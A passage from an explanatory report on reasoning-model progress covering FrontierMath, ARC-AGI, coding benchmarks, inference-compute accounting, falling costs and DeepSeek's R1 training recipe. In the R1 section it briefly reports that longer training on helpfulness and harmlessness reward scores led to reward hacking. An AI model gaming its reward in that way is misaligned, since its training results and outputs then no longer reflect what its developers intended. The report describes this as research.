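Christiano also wrote in advance that a win would raise his probability of a hard, or very sudden, takeoff from 30 to about 50 per cent. But he thought the bet was a poor test of whether trends can be extrapolated, because theorem proving had attracted little investment and had hardly any trend. The gold medal is therefore better evidence that progress in a neglected field can surprise people than that an established trend broke.

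### Research mathematics

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released in November 2024, is a set of several hundred unpublished problems with answers that a program can check. Leading models solved under 2 per cent of them at first, according to the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). The mathematician Terence Tao thought it might be several years before AI could solve the hardest ones. Six weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25 per cent, when no other model had reached 10 per cent, according to Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*.

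Independent tests do not confirm a jump of that size. OpenAI ran the o3 test itself, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that the company may have used more inference compute, stronger supporting tools or a different selection of problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the best score in Epoch AI's results in September 2025 was only 24.8 per cent, from GPT-5. The released version of o3 ranked below four other models.

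OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. *Thinking Machines* (2025) describes the dispute that followed when people learned that the company had access to nearly all the problems and solutions, with only a verbal agreement not to train on them. Later results show no clear sign of cheating. On the hardest problems, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 per cent of those Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI and 25 per cent of the others.

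Those hardest problems form Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote 50 of them, each condensing a research project of several weeks. Epoch AI suggested that AI might not solve some of them for decades. Fourteen months later, AI systems had solved every problem in the revised set at least once.

Two of the scores in between come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) is the source for Google's mathematics system, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives the June 2026 scores.

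| System | Version of Tier 4 | Score | Right answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | Original | about 5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | 0.6 |
| AI co-mathematician, May 2026 | Original | 48% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.5, June 2026 | Revised | about 75% | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Revised | 88% | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Revised | 97.6% | 40 |

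The ratio in the last column grew about 1.6-fold a month from July 2025 to June 2026, and about 1.8-fold a month from June to September. This growth is extremely fast but fairly steady, and much of the apparent leap in early 2026 came from models passing through the middle of the scale. The later rate is uncertain because only 41 private problems remain. henry gives Fable 5 a score of 90.2 per cent, which is only one more problem solved but would lower the later rate to about 1.6-fold a month as well.

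Faulty problems also distort the series. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 revision corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If correct solutions to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect solver would have scored 62 per cent on the original version. The corrections may therefore explain part of the rise from 48 to 75 per cent. Google's system also had no limit on how much computing it could use, unlike the models in Epoch AI's standard tests.

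Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to nearly solved in 14 months without any single model departing sharply from the underlying rate of progress. The benchmark did not exist when reasoning models first arrived, so it cannot show what happened then.

### Abstract puzzles

Each ARC-AGI puzzle gives a few examples of coloured grids changed by a hidden rule, which the solver must work out and apply to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but the best GPT models' scores rose only from 0 per cent in 2020 to 5 per cent in 2024.

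o1-preview did not change this much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from the organisation that runs the tests, reports 18 per cent on a semi-private set of puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model, scored 14 per cent and took 0.3 minutes per puzzle instead of 4.2. ARC Prize thought that o1-preview was good at reusing familiar patterns of reasoning, which helps on the AIME, but poor at inventing new ones.

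The leap came with o3 in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) tested it at two levels of inference compute:

| Setting | Samples per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Higher compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

ARC Prize called o3's result a "step-function increase" in capability. The ratio of right to wrong answers rose 14-fold in the three months between o1-preview and o3's cheaper setting, so the logistic curve does not explain the increase. Running o3 with 172 times as much compute only about doubled the ratio.

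The costs are estimates, and ARC Prize has since restated them using the price of the later o3-pro. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2024) reported in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that 400 public puzzles cost $6,677, or about $17 each. A person would solve a puzzle for about $5.

o3's result was a jump for general-purpose language models but a much smaller one for AI as a whole, because other systems had already made much more progress on these puzzles than the GPT models. Ryan Greenblatt had reached 43 per cent by having GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs per puzzle and checking them against the examples. A combination of inexpensive entries in a public contest had scored 81 per cent on another set of puzzles. OpenAI had also trained the version of o3 that was tested on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize did not know how much that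 had helped.

The gain also did not carry over to harder puzzles of the same type. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize found that it scored under 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares a standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes, with one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

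| Reasoning effort | Astra with the standard harness | Astra with the provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness thus made more difference than the amount of thinking. These two features had already tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). News coverage then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol had used the standard harness.

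When both models used the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, a 20-fold increase in the ratio of right to wrong. That is still a very large step between two successive models, and ARC Prize again called it a step-function change. ARC Prize also warned that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

### Programming

Programming contest ratings have no maximum, so the logistic effect cannot exaggerate a rise in them. On Codeforces, o1 was rated 865 points above GPT-4o, and the version of o1 with extra programming training reached 1,807. Three months later, OpenAI reported a rating of 2,727 for o3, which would place it among roughly the 200 best human competitors. Interconnects notes that o3's result used voting among an undisclosed number of answers, so the last increase partly reflects more inference compute. Even so, these ratings are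 among the best evidence for a jump on a particular kind of task.

SWE-bench Verified is closer to ordinary work. A model has to fix real problems that users reported in open-source software, and its fix counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. OpenAI announced a score of 71.7 per cent for o3, well above any earlier result. However, the score depends on the quality of those tests, which can be strict enough to fail a valid solution or loose enough to pass a fix that a maintainer would reject.

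By 2026 developers differed in where their gains were largest. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that Claude Fable 5.1 remained ahead of Astra on software. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that most generations of Claude models have been better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their general level would suggest. Both fields have checkable answers, so the difference probably reflects what each company chose to train for.

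### Where reasoning training helped little

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on every benchmark where it had scores for both. On about 10 per cent of the benchmarks, the reasoning models were no better on average. On most of the others, they scored more than five percentage points higher.

Reasoning models gained little on GeoBench, which tests how well a model can guess where a photograph was taken, or on Lech Mazur's creative writing benchmark, which measures how coherent and engaging a model's stories are. OpenAI's raters, who compared anonymous answers, strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for personal writing or editing text.

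Epoch AI thinks the gains were uneven largely because reinforcement learning needs a reliable check, and no program can reliably tell a good story from a dull one. AidanBench, which tests creative answers to open-ended questions, is an exception: o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model known for good writing. Poor image understanding might explain the small gains on GeoBench, which tests whether models can locate photographs, but reasoning models did improve on another visual test, VPCT. Developers had probably also put much more effort into mathematics than into locating photographs.

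Benchmarks favour questions with clear answers, so the figure of 10 per cent is weak evidence of how many real tasks failed to improve. In a job where most of the work is hard to check, the share of tasks with little gain could be much larger.

### Newer evidence on tasks that are hard to check

The Olympiad gold medals were an early sign that gains could spread to tasks that are hard to verify, because a program cannot easily mark a written proof. Epoch AI says that OpenAI's work on the Olympiad included general techniques for such tasks.

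Open research problems are a more demanding test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 significant unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. With one attempt and a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other leading models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five.

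These problems had defeated mathematicians, which partly explains the contrast with 97.6 per cent on Tier 4. The format of the answer also matters, because Tier 4 requires only a final answer. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, told reporters that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts. Writing a full proof in Lean can be a huge task in itself. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

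Individual successes look more dramatic. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten major open problems for roughly $2,000 in tokens. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two older models could also produce one of these results once someone asked them. Part of the apparent leap therefore came from asking the right questions. Noam Brown acknowledged that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success.

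According to Epoch AI, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. Only 6 per cent of the August papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

Outside mathematics, measuring progress on such tasks requires human judges. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare AI work on real freelance projects with that of human professionals. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that text-only tests with short tasks and easy grading are now obsolete. As tests like the Remote Labor Index replace them, scores may show less of the advantage that reasoning training gives on easily graded questions.

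### Which reading an uneven gain supports

Most of the large gains came on tasks that have checkable answers and benefit from long calculation or search. If the gains were ordinary variation around a trend, they should have been spread across unrelated tests. Their concentration suggests a common cause and supports the view that reasoning training produced a real jump in competition mathematics and contest programming.

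It is much weaker evidence for a jump in AI as a whole. A sudden rise in general intelligence should have improved biology answers and short stories too, though perhaps by less. Performance on practical software work did not jump at first either. o1-preview's time horizon on METR's tasks was slightly below the earlier trend, even though its contest rating was 450 points above GPT-4o's. This supports Christiano's expectation that economic value grows more smoothly than scores on particular tests.

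## Whether the gains stay on trend once inference compute is counted

Trends in test scores don't account for the compute used to produce each answer. If a reasoning model writes 30 times as many tokens as an ordinary model on the same question, its lead over the earlier trend could shrink or disappear when models are compared at equal inference compute.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord estimated that the first reasoning models cost roughly 1 per cent more to train, while their best results could take 30 times as much inference on every question. Leading developers already spent more on running their models than on training them, so the extra inference affects their budgets far more.

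### Three ways to hold spending fixed

The simplest correction compares models at equal tokens, but the result depends on which model sets the limit. The reasoning model loses most of its lead if its answers must be as short as the ordinary model's, but stays far ahead if the ordinary model can use as many tokens as it does. Extra tokens helped little until models were trained to use them. DeepSeek found, for example, that combining 16 attempts per problem hardly raised GPT-4o's score in competition mathematics.

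Models that use the same number of tokens can also differ in how much compute they use, because a larger model uses more compute per token. Comparing models at equal cost per task avoids this problem and is closer to what customers care about. But prices also reflect profit margins and the cost of chips, so a price cut can look like an improvement in the model.

A developer deciding what to build would look at total computing over the model's life:

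lifetime compute = training compute + number of answers × compute per answer

Suppose an ordinary model takes 100 units of compute to train and another 100 to answer all the questions it ever receives. The developer can improve it by using ten times as much compute for pretraining, or by training it to reason through long answers that take 30 times as much compute.

| Model | Training | Answers | Total |
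|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Ten times the pretraining | 1,000 | 316 | 1,316 |
| Reasoning, every answer long | 101 | 3,000 | 3,101 |
| Reasoning, one answer in ten long | 101 | 390 | 491 |

The second row uses an approximation from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025) that model size grows with the square root of training compute, so a model with ten times the pretraining takes about 3.2 times as much compute per answer. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training was worth about ten times the pretraining. If so, the larger model and the reasoning model would do about equally well on hard questions, and reasoning would take less compute overall as long as fewer than about 38 per cent of answers were long.

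Being able to vary inference compute by question is an advantage. As Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a developer can use 1,000 times more compute on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple one, while a larger pretrained model needs more compute for every question. But if every answer needed 100 times as much compute, a developer with the same chips could handle only 1 per cent as many tasks.

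### How much of Claude's gain came from longer answers

Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, applied the equal-token correction to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They make a useful pair because the newer model was probably the older one with reasoning training added, and users can set how long it thinks. Using Epoch AI's test data, he took four steps:

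1. Plot the reasoning model's scores at several thinking budgets against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic axis.
2. Draw a straight line through the points.
3. Read off the score that the reasoning model would get with as few tokens as the ordinary model used.
4. Credit training with the gap between that score and the ordinary model's, and credit longer answers with the rest of the gain.

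| Test | Points from training | Points from longer answers | Total | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 34 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 24 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 49 | 92% |

The longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond. A straight line cannot be right over the whole range. Ord thinks using one exaggerates the imbalance on Mock AIME, but S-shaped curves also gave reasoning training the smaller share. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better base model than its predecessor, reasoning training deserves even less credit than the table shows. The larger weakness of his analysis is that it covers only one pair of models, from one company.

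Epoch AI had studied the same pair and concluded that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Its conclusion differs mainly because it credited training with everything Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained with extended thinking switched off. But it also found that, even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of that gain came from longer answers.

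On MATH, the choice of dividing line explains most of the disagreement. A gain of 28 points from 30 times the tokens is about 5.7 points per doubling. If the version without extended thinking produced twice as many tokens as its predecessor, training would account for about 12 of the 34 points, or 34 per cent, under Epoch AI's method. If it produced three times as many, training would account for about 15 points, or 44 per cent. Ord's figure is 18 per cent.

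The two analyses also used different units. Ord counted percentage points, while Epoch AI used compute-equivalent gain, where the two contributions multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain is about 3.2x from each. The two scales can divide the same improvement differently because going from 90 to 95 per cent can correspond to much more pretraining than going from 50 to 55.

Ord's method is better for a like-for-like comparison because it holds the number of tokens fixed, but it understates what reasoning training achieved. On MATH, training alone added 6 points, and longer answers without training would probably have added few, so most of the 34-point gain needed both. If longer answers alone would have added nothing, splitting the remaining 28 points equally between training and longer answers attributes 20 of the 34 points to training. Ord himself says that training taught the model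 to use the longer chains productively.

### Why 10,000 times more training might match 100 times more inference

The Claude comparison covers only the first step, from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. To estimate what further reinforcement learning would bring, Ord returned to OpenAI's two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME. Each chart's horizontal axis covers about a hundredfold increase in compute.

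| What OpenAI increased 100-fold | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | about 20% | about 80% | 30 |
| Reinforcement learning compute | about 33% | about 66% | 16.5 |

The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases. In other words, the equivalent increase in reinforcement learning is the square of the increase in inference:

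reinforcement learning multiple = (inference multiple)²

A hundredfold increase in inference compute therefore matches a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, and a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute matches about a threefold increase in inference compute. The 10,000 figure is rounded. At the table's reading of 16.5 points per tenfold increase in training compute, a 60-point gain would need 60 ÷ 16.5 = 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times the compute.

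Ord found some support in later results. OpenAI's training chart for o3 shows accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over four tenfold increases in training, or 15.5 points for each. o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning. Comparing o3 with GPT-5 shows the same threefold difference in tokens, but this is weaker evidence because Ord had to assume that OpenAI had increased reinforcement learning tenfold again.

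He also estimated that an improvement as large as one GPT generation would take a million times more reinforcement learning. He got this by assuming that 100 times more pretraining is worth 1,000 times more inference, then squaring the 1,000. The 1,000 is at the high end of earlier estimates. Jones's exchange rate for Hex gives 225 instead, which would lower the answer to about 50,000. Villalobos and Atkinson put the figure for reasoning tasks at 100 to 1,000, so the answer could be from 10,000 to a million.

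Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute while it made up only a small share of that total. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point by July 2025. Ord expected that reinforcement learning could perhaps be scaled up tenfold once more beyond GPT-5 without greatly increasing the total. After that, he thought, most of the gains from compute would have to come from longer answers, which require more compute every time the model is used.

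### Epoch AI's reply

The most direct response is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). Its author agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer answers useful, and that on tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, increasing inference often looks more efficient than increasing reinforcement learning. But the author is suspicious of the figure of 10,000, because it depends on slopes read from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis.

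Better training algorithms could also change the training slope. Epoch AI cites work on reinforcement learning scaling laws by Khatri and colleagues (2025), in which a newer method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO as compute increased. Ord's exponent is the inference slope divided by the training slope. If the training slope doubled from 16.5 to 33 points, the exponent would fall from about 2 to about 1, and 100 times more inference would match about 100 times more reinforcement learning instead of 10,000.

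Those experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3, so the new slope may not hold at the scale of those models. But they show that the slope depends on the algorithm. OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a tiny part of the company's costs. Ord's figure is best read as an estimate for OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025, on one kind of mathematics test.

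The reply's other argument is that expensive answers soon become cheap. In April 2025, OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at its low effort setting needed about 5 million for the same score. The number of tokens fell by a factor of nearly nine, but each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three. At that pace, the same score would become about five times cheaper over a full year.

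Epoch AI gives several reasons for the fall. Developers can train small models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and run them on better chips. It also warns that small models trained by imitation tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. These reasons weaken Ord's claim that high inference costs will persist, but they do not affect his decomposition, because a score that becomes cheap in a year may still have been expensive when the model came out.

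### How quickly a fixed score gets cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues combined Epoch AI's test results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the price per token, then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time. Among the models offering the best value, that cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on GPQA Diamond and Mock AIME. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, the average fall was similar but much less certain. After separating out the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, the researchers attributed a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms.

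A later Epoch AI report by Emberson and Roodman tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests. That cost fell by 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the measurements begin only in 2023. The price of a new level of performance falls by 66 per cent a quarter at first and by 32 per cent a quarter after two years, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Emberson and Roodman think developers may charge extra for new abilities until competitors catch up.

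Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that o3 cost 30 cents per question to score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, after correcting for guesses. GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, a roughly 725-fold fall. They date o3 to January 2025 and put the interval at just under 18 months, but OpenAI released o3 itself in April, which would make the fall even faster. Either way, the cost fell much faster than the average of 13-fold a year, so this example is a poor guide to the usual pace.

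In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), the economist Louis Zhu asked a different question and found a much slower decline. Zhu built a hedonic price index, which estimates how prices change after accounting for changes in quality. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given level of capability fell by about 40 per cent a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95 per cent interval of about 10 to 59 per cent. The price of a completed task also depends on the number of tokens used, and Zhu's data did not establish that this price fell.

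| Study | What it tracks | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given score among best-value models | 5–10x |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 13x |
| Zhu, per token | List prices of models across the market, adjusted for capability | 1.7x |
| Zhu, per task | Cost of a completed task, adjusted for capability | None established |

These results are compatible because Zhu's index covers models across the market, including many that offer poor value, while Emberson and Roodman follow only the cheapest. The data per task are also limited, since they rely on token counts from mid-2026 for every earlier month and cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of the cheapest. The cheapest models are the more relevant group for judging what a customer could have bought at a given price.

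Zhu also found that removing six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data hardly changed how models ranked. But with two of Zhu's three statistical methods, it changed the distances between models enough to make the estimated yearly price decline much smaller. This problem affects any capability index. A jump on the Epoch Capabilities Index is also a distance between models, so its size could be wrong even if the ranking is reliable.

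### Why the best scores still became more expensive

Matching earlier models' scores became cheaper, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on the tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Some of the progress at the frontier therefore came from spending more.

To find out how much, they fitted two equations to the scores. In the first, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers depends only on the date t:

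ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = a + bt

The second also includes the cost of running the test:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = a + ct + d log(cost)

Here b is the total rate of progress and c is the rate at constant cost. If c is half of b, half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. This was roughly the result on GPQA Diamond. Holding cost fixed made much less difference on AIME problems and SWE-bench Verified, although the SWE-bench sample had only 19 models.

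This seems to conflict with Ord's decomposition, in which longer answers mattered most on Mock AIME and least on GPQA Diamond. The results may differ because the analyses cover different periods. Ord compared two models released four months apart, whereas Gundlach and colleagues followed many models over 19 months, long enough for developers to train cheaper models to solve the same problems. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved mathematics and programming without directly raising the cost of each answer. If so, longer answers produced much of the first gain in mathematics, and later training lowered the cost of achieving it.

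### Comparing AI with the cost of a person

METR reports the longest tasks a model can complete with as much compute as is useful, so its time horizons don't account for cost. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used METR's chart of performance against spending to calculate an hourly price for each model. He divided the cost of a task by the time a skilled person would need for it. For comparison, a human software engineer cost about $120 an hour.

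Each model had a length of task at which it was cheapest per hour. At that length, the price ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Longer tasks were much more expensive:

| Model | Task length for a person | Cost per human-hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | about $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | about $120 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | about $350 |

For GPT-5, a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much in total. A person's wages rise roughly in proportion to the length of the task. So at these task lengths, GPT-5 gained less from extra spending than a person gains from extra time.

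At the limit of its time horizon, a model also fails half the time, so each success costs at least twice the price shown. But METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models at that point, and Ord thinks the true costs may be several times lower, so the evidence that o3 cost more than a person is weak. An error in the price per token can't as easily explain the steep rise in cost with task length, because it would affect short and long tasks alike.

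Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, even at their cheapest task length. So what AI could do at a competitive price probably grew more slowly than METR's headline figures. o1-preview was already slightly behind the earlier trend in time horizons, so correcting for cost could only put it further behind, unless the models that set the trend had also become more expensive.

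### What remains of the jump and the steeper slope

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, o1 was about 1.6 years ahead of the earlier trend. One way to correct this for cost is to ask when customers could have had the same performance at the price of an ordinary model. Suppose o1 used 30 times as many tokens at the same price per token. The time needed for the price to fall 30-fold is

years = log 30 ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

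| Yearly fall in cost | Years until o1's performance costs 30 times less | Lead remaining out of 1.6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 2.1 | none |
| 10x | 1.5 | 0.1 years |
| 13x | 1.3 | 0.3 years |
| 75x (66 per cent a quarter) | 0.8 | 0.8 years |

At most of these rates, o1's level of performance became available at the old price at about the time the old trend would have reached it anyway. Only the fastest rate leaves o1 with a substantial lead, and that rate applies to the first months after a new level of performance appears. The calculation is rough because the 30-fold figure comes from Claude on one mathematics test, and o1 may have used more or fewer extra tokens. The old trend also wasn't adjusted for cost. If ordinary models were getting cheaper as they improved, progress at a fixed price was faster than the old trend suggests, and o1's lead would be even smaller.

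Counting inference compute removes most of the jump in performance for a customer with a fixed, modest budget. At that budget, the best available performance rose more gradually. The jump remains for customers willing to pay more. In December 2024, they could get far better answers to competition mathematics problems from o1 than from GPT-4o, even if GPT-4o made many attempts.

The steeper slope is more likely to remain after correcting for inference compute. Epoch AI puts progress at 14 index points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. If the GPQA Diamond result applied to the whole index, about half of the 14 points would remain at a fixed cost, which is close to the old rate. If the results for mathematics and programming applied instead, most of the 14 would remain. Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from those two fields, so a real acceleration there seems more likely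 than not. For science questions that depend more on knowledge, higher spending might account for nearly all of the acceleration.

The earlier trend depended on growing compute too, since developers increased pretraining compute about a hundredfold with each GPT generation. Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026 that all forms of compute scaling need exponentially growing inputs to produce steady gains. A comparison is biased towards finding no acceleration if it corrects reasoning models' gains for inference compute but doesn't correct earlier models' gains for the growth in pretraining compute.

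Researchers need scores at several fixed costs per task, for non-reasoning models from 2023 and 2024 as well as later reasoning models, to tell whether progress sped up at a given cost. Gundlach and colleagues' price data begin only five months before o1-preview, too late to establish the earlier rate. If the score available for, say, 10 cents a question rose no faster after September 2024 than before, higher spending would explain the change in the trend. A rise twice as fast would mean that progress sped up even without higher spending per question.

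Measuring the level jump requires a controlled comparison that only developers can easily make. They would take one base model, train copies with different amounts of reinforcement learning, and test each copy at the same range of token budgets. The results would show how much training improves performance at equal tokens and how much it extends the useful length of an answer. Publishing the numbers missing from the axes of the o1 charts would also help, since the dispute over 10,000x depends largely on two slopes. To estimate lifetime compute, outsiders would also need to know what share of customers' questions receives long answers, because reasoning improves performance while adding little to lifetime compute only if that share is fairly low.

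## How quickly other laboratories reproduced the method

OpenAI had the only public reasoning model for about ten weeks. DeepSeek released a preview of its own in November 2024, Alibaba followed eight days later, and by the end of February 2025 Google, Moonshot AI, xAI and Anthropic had also released reasoning models. The table compares the models on the 2024 AIME, with one attempt per problem, and on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

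| Date | Model | Developer | Months after o1-preview | AIME 2024 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 0 | 44.6% | 135.8 |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 2.3 | 52.5% | – |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 2.5 | 50.0% | – |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 3.2 | 60.0% | 136.2 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4.3 | 79.8% | 139.7 |
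| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 4.3 | 77.5% | – |
| 17 February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | 5.2 | – | 139.1 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 5.4 | – | 141.8 |

Most of the AIME scores come from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), but the developers reported those for R1-Lite-Preview and Kimi k1.5. The ECI scores come from Epoch AI, which tested a January version of Gemini. Epoch AI dates Grok 3 to April, so Grok's score is only a rough guide to what xAI showed in February.

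Rivals caught up sooner in competition mathematics than in other areas. QwQ beat o1-preview on the AIME but scored lower on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Alibaba reported 65.2 per cent for QwQ and DeepSeek measured 54.5 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent for o1-preview. By the end of February, no rival had reached the full o1's ECI score of 142.7, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within a point of it.

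### How DeepSeek built R1

R1 had the most influence on other researchers because DeepSeek released the model's weights and described its method. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* (2025), a review of the year in AI, credits R1 with showing the rest of the world how to build reasoning models. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the *Nature* paper, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the company "basically showed its hand".

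DeepSeek used R1-Zero, the model it had trained by reinforcement learning alone, to produce examples for R1. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of questions, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable. People rewrote some in a more natural style, DeepSeek-V3 (the company's ordinary chat model) rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. Training then had four stages:

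1. DeepSeek trained the base model on these examples.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to questions with checkable answers. Because R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese, the model also earned a reward for keeping to one language.
3. The resulting model wrote about 600,000 correct solutions. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained the base model afresh on the whole set.
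4. A second round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. In the last 400, DeepSeek added scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from neural networks. It kept this part short because longer training on such scores led to reward hacking.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives scores after each stage:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 46.6% |
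| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 1,534 | 71.7% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 1,687 | 72.0% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 1,746 | 78.1% |
| R1, after stage 4 | 79.8% | 2,029 | 83.3% |

The extra stages raised R1's programming rating 585 points above R1-Zero's but lowered its scores on some other tests. R1 scored 78.8 per cent on the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad, compared with 88.1 for R1-Zero, and 71.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 75.8.

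### How close R1 came to o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. It took o1's scores from official reports because the model was difficult to access from mainland China.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces rating | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
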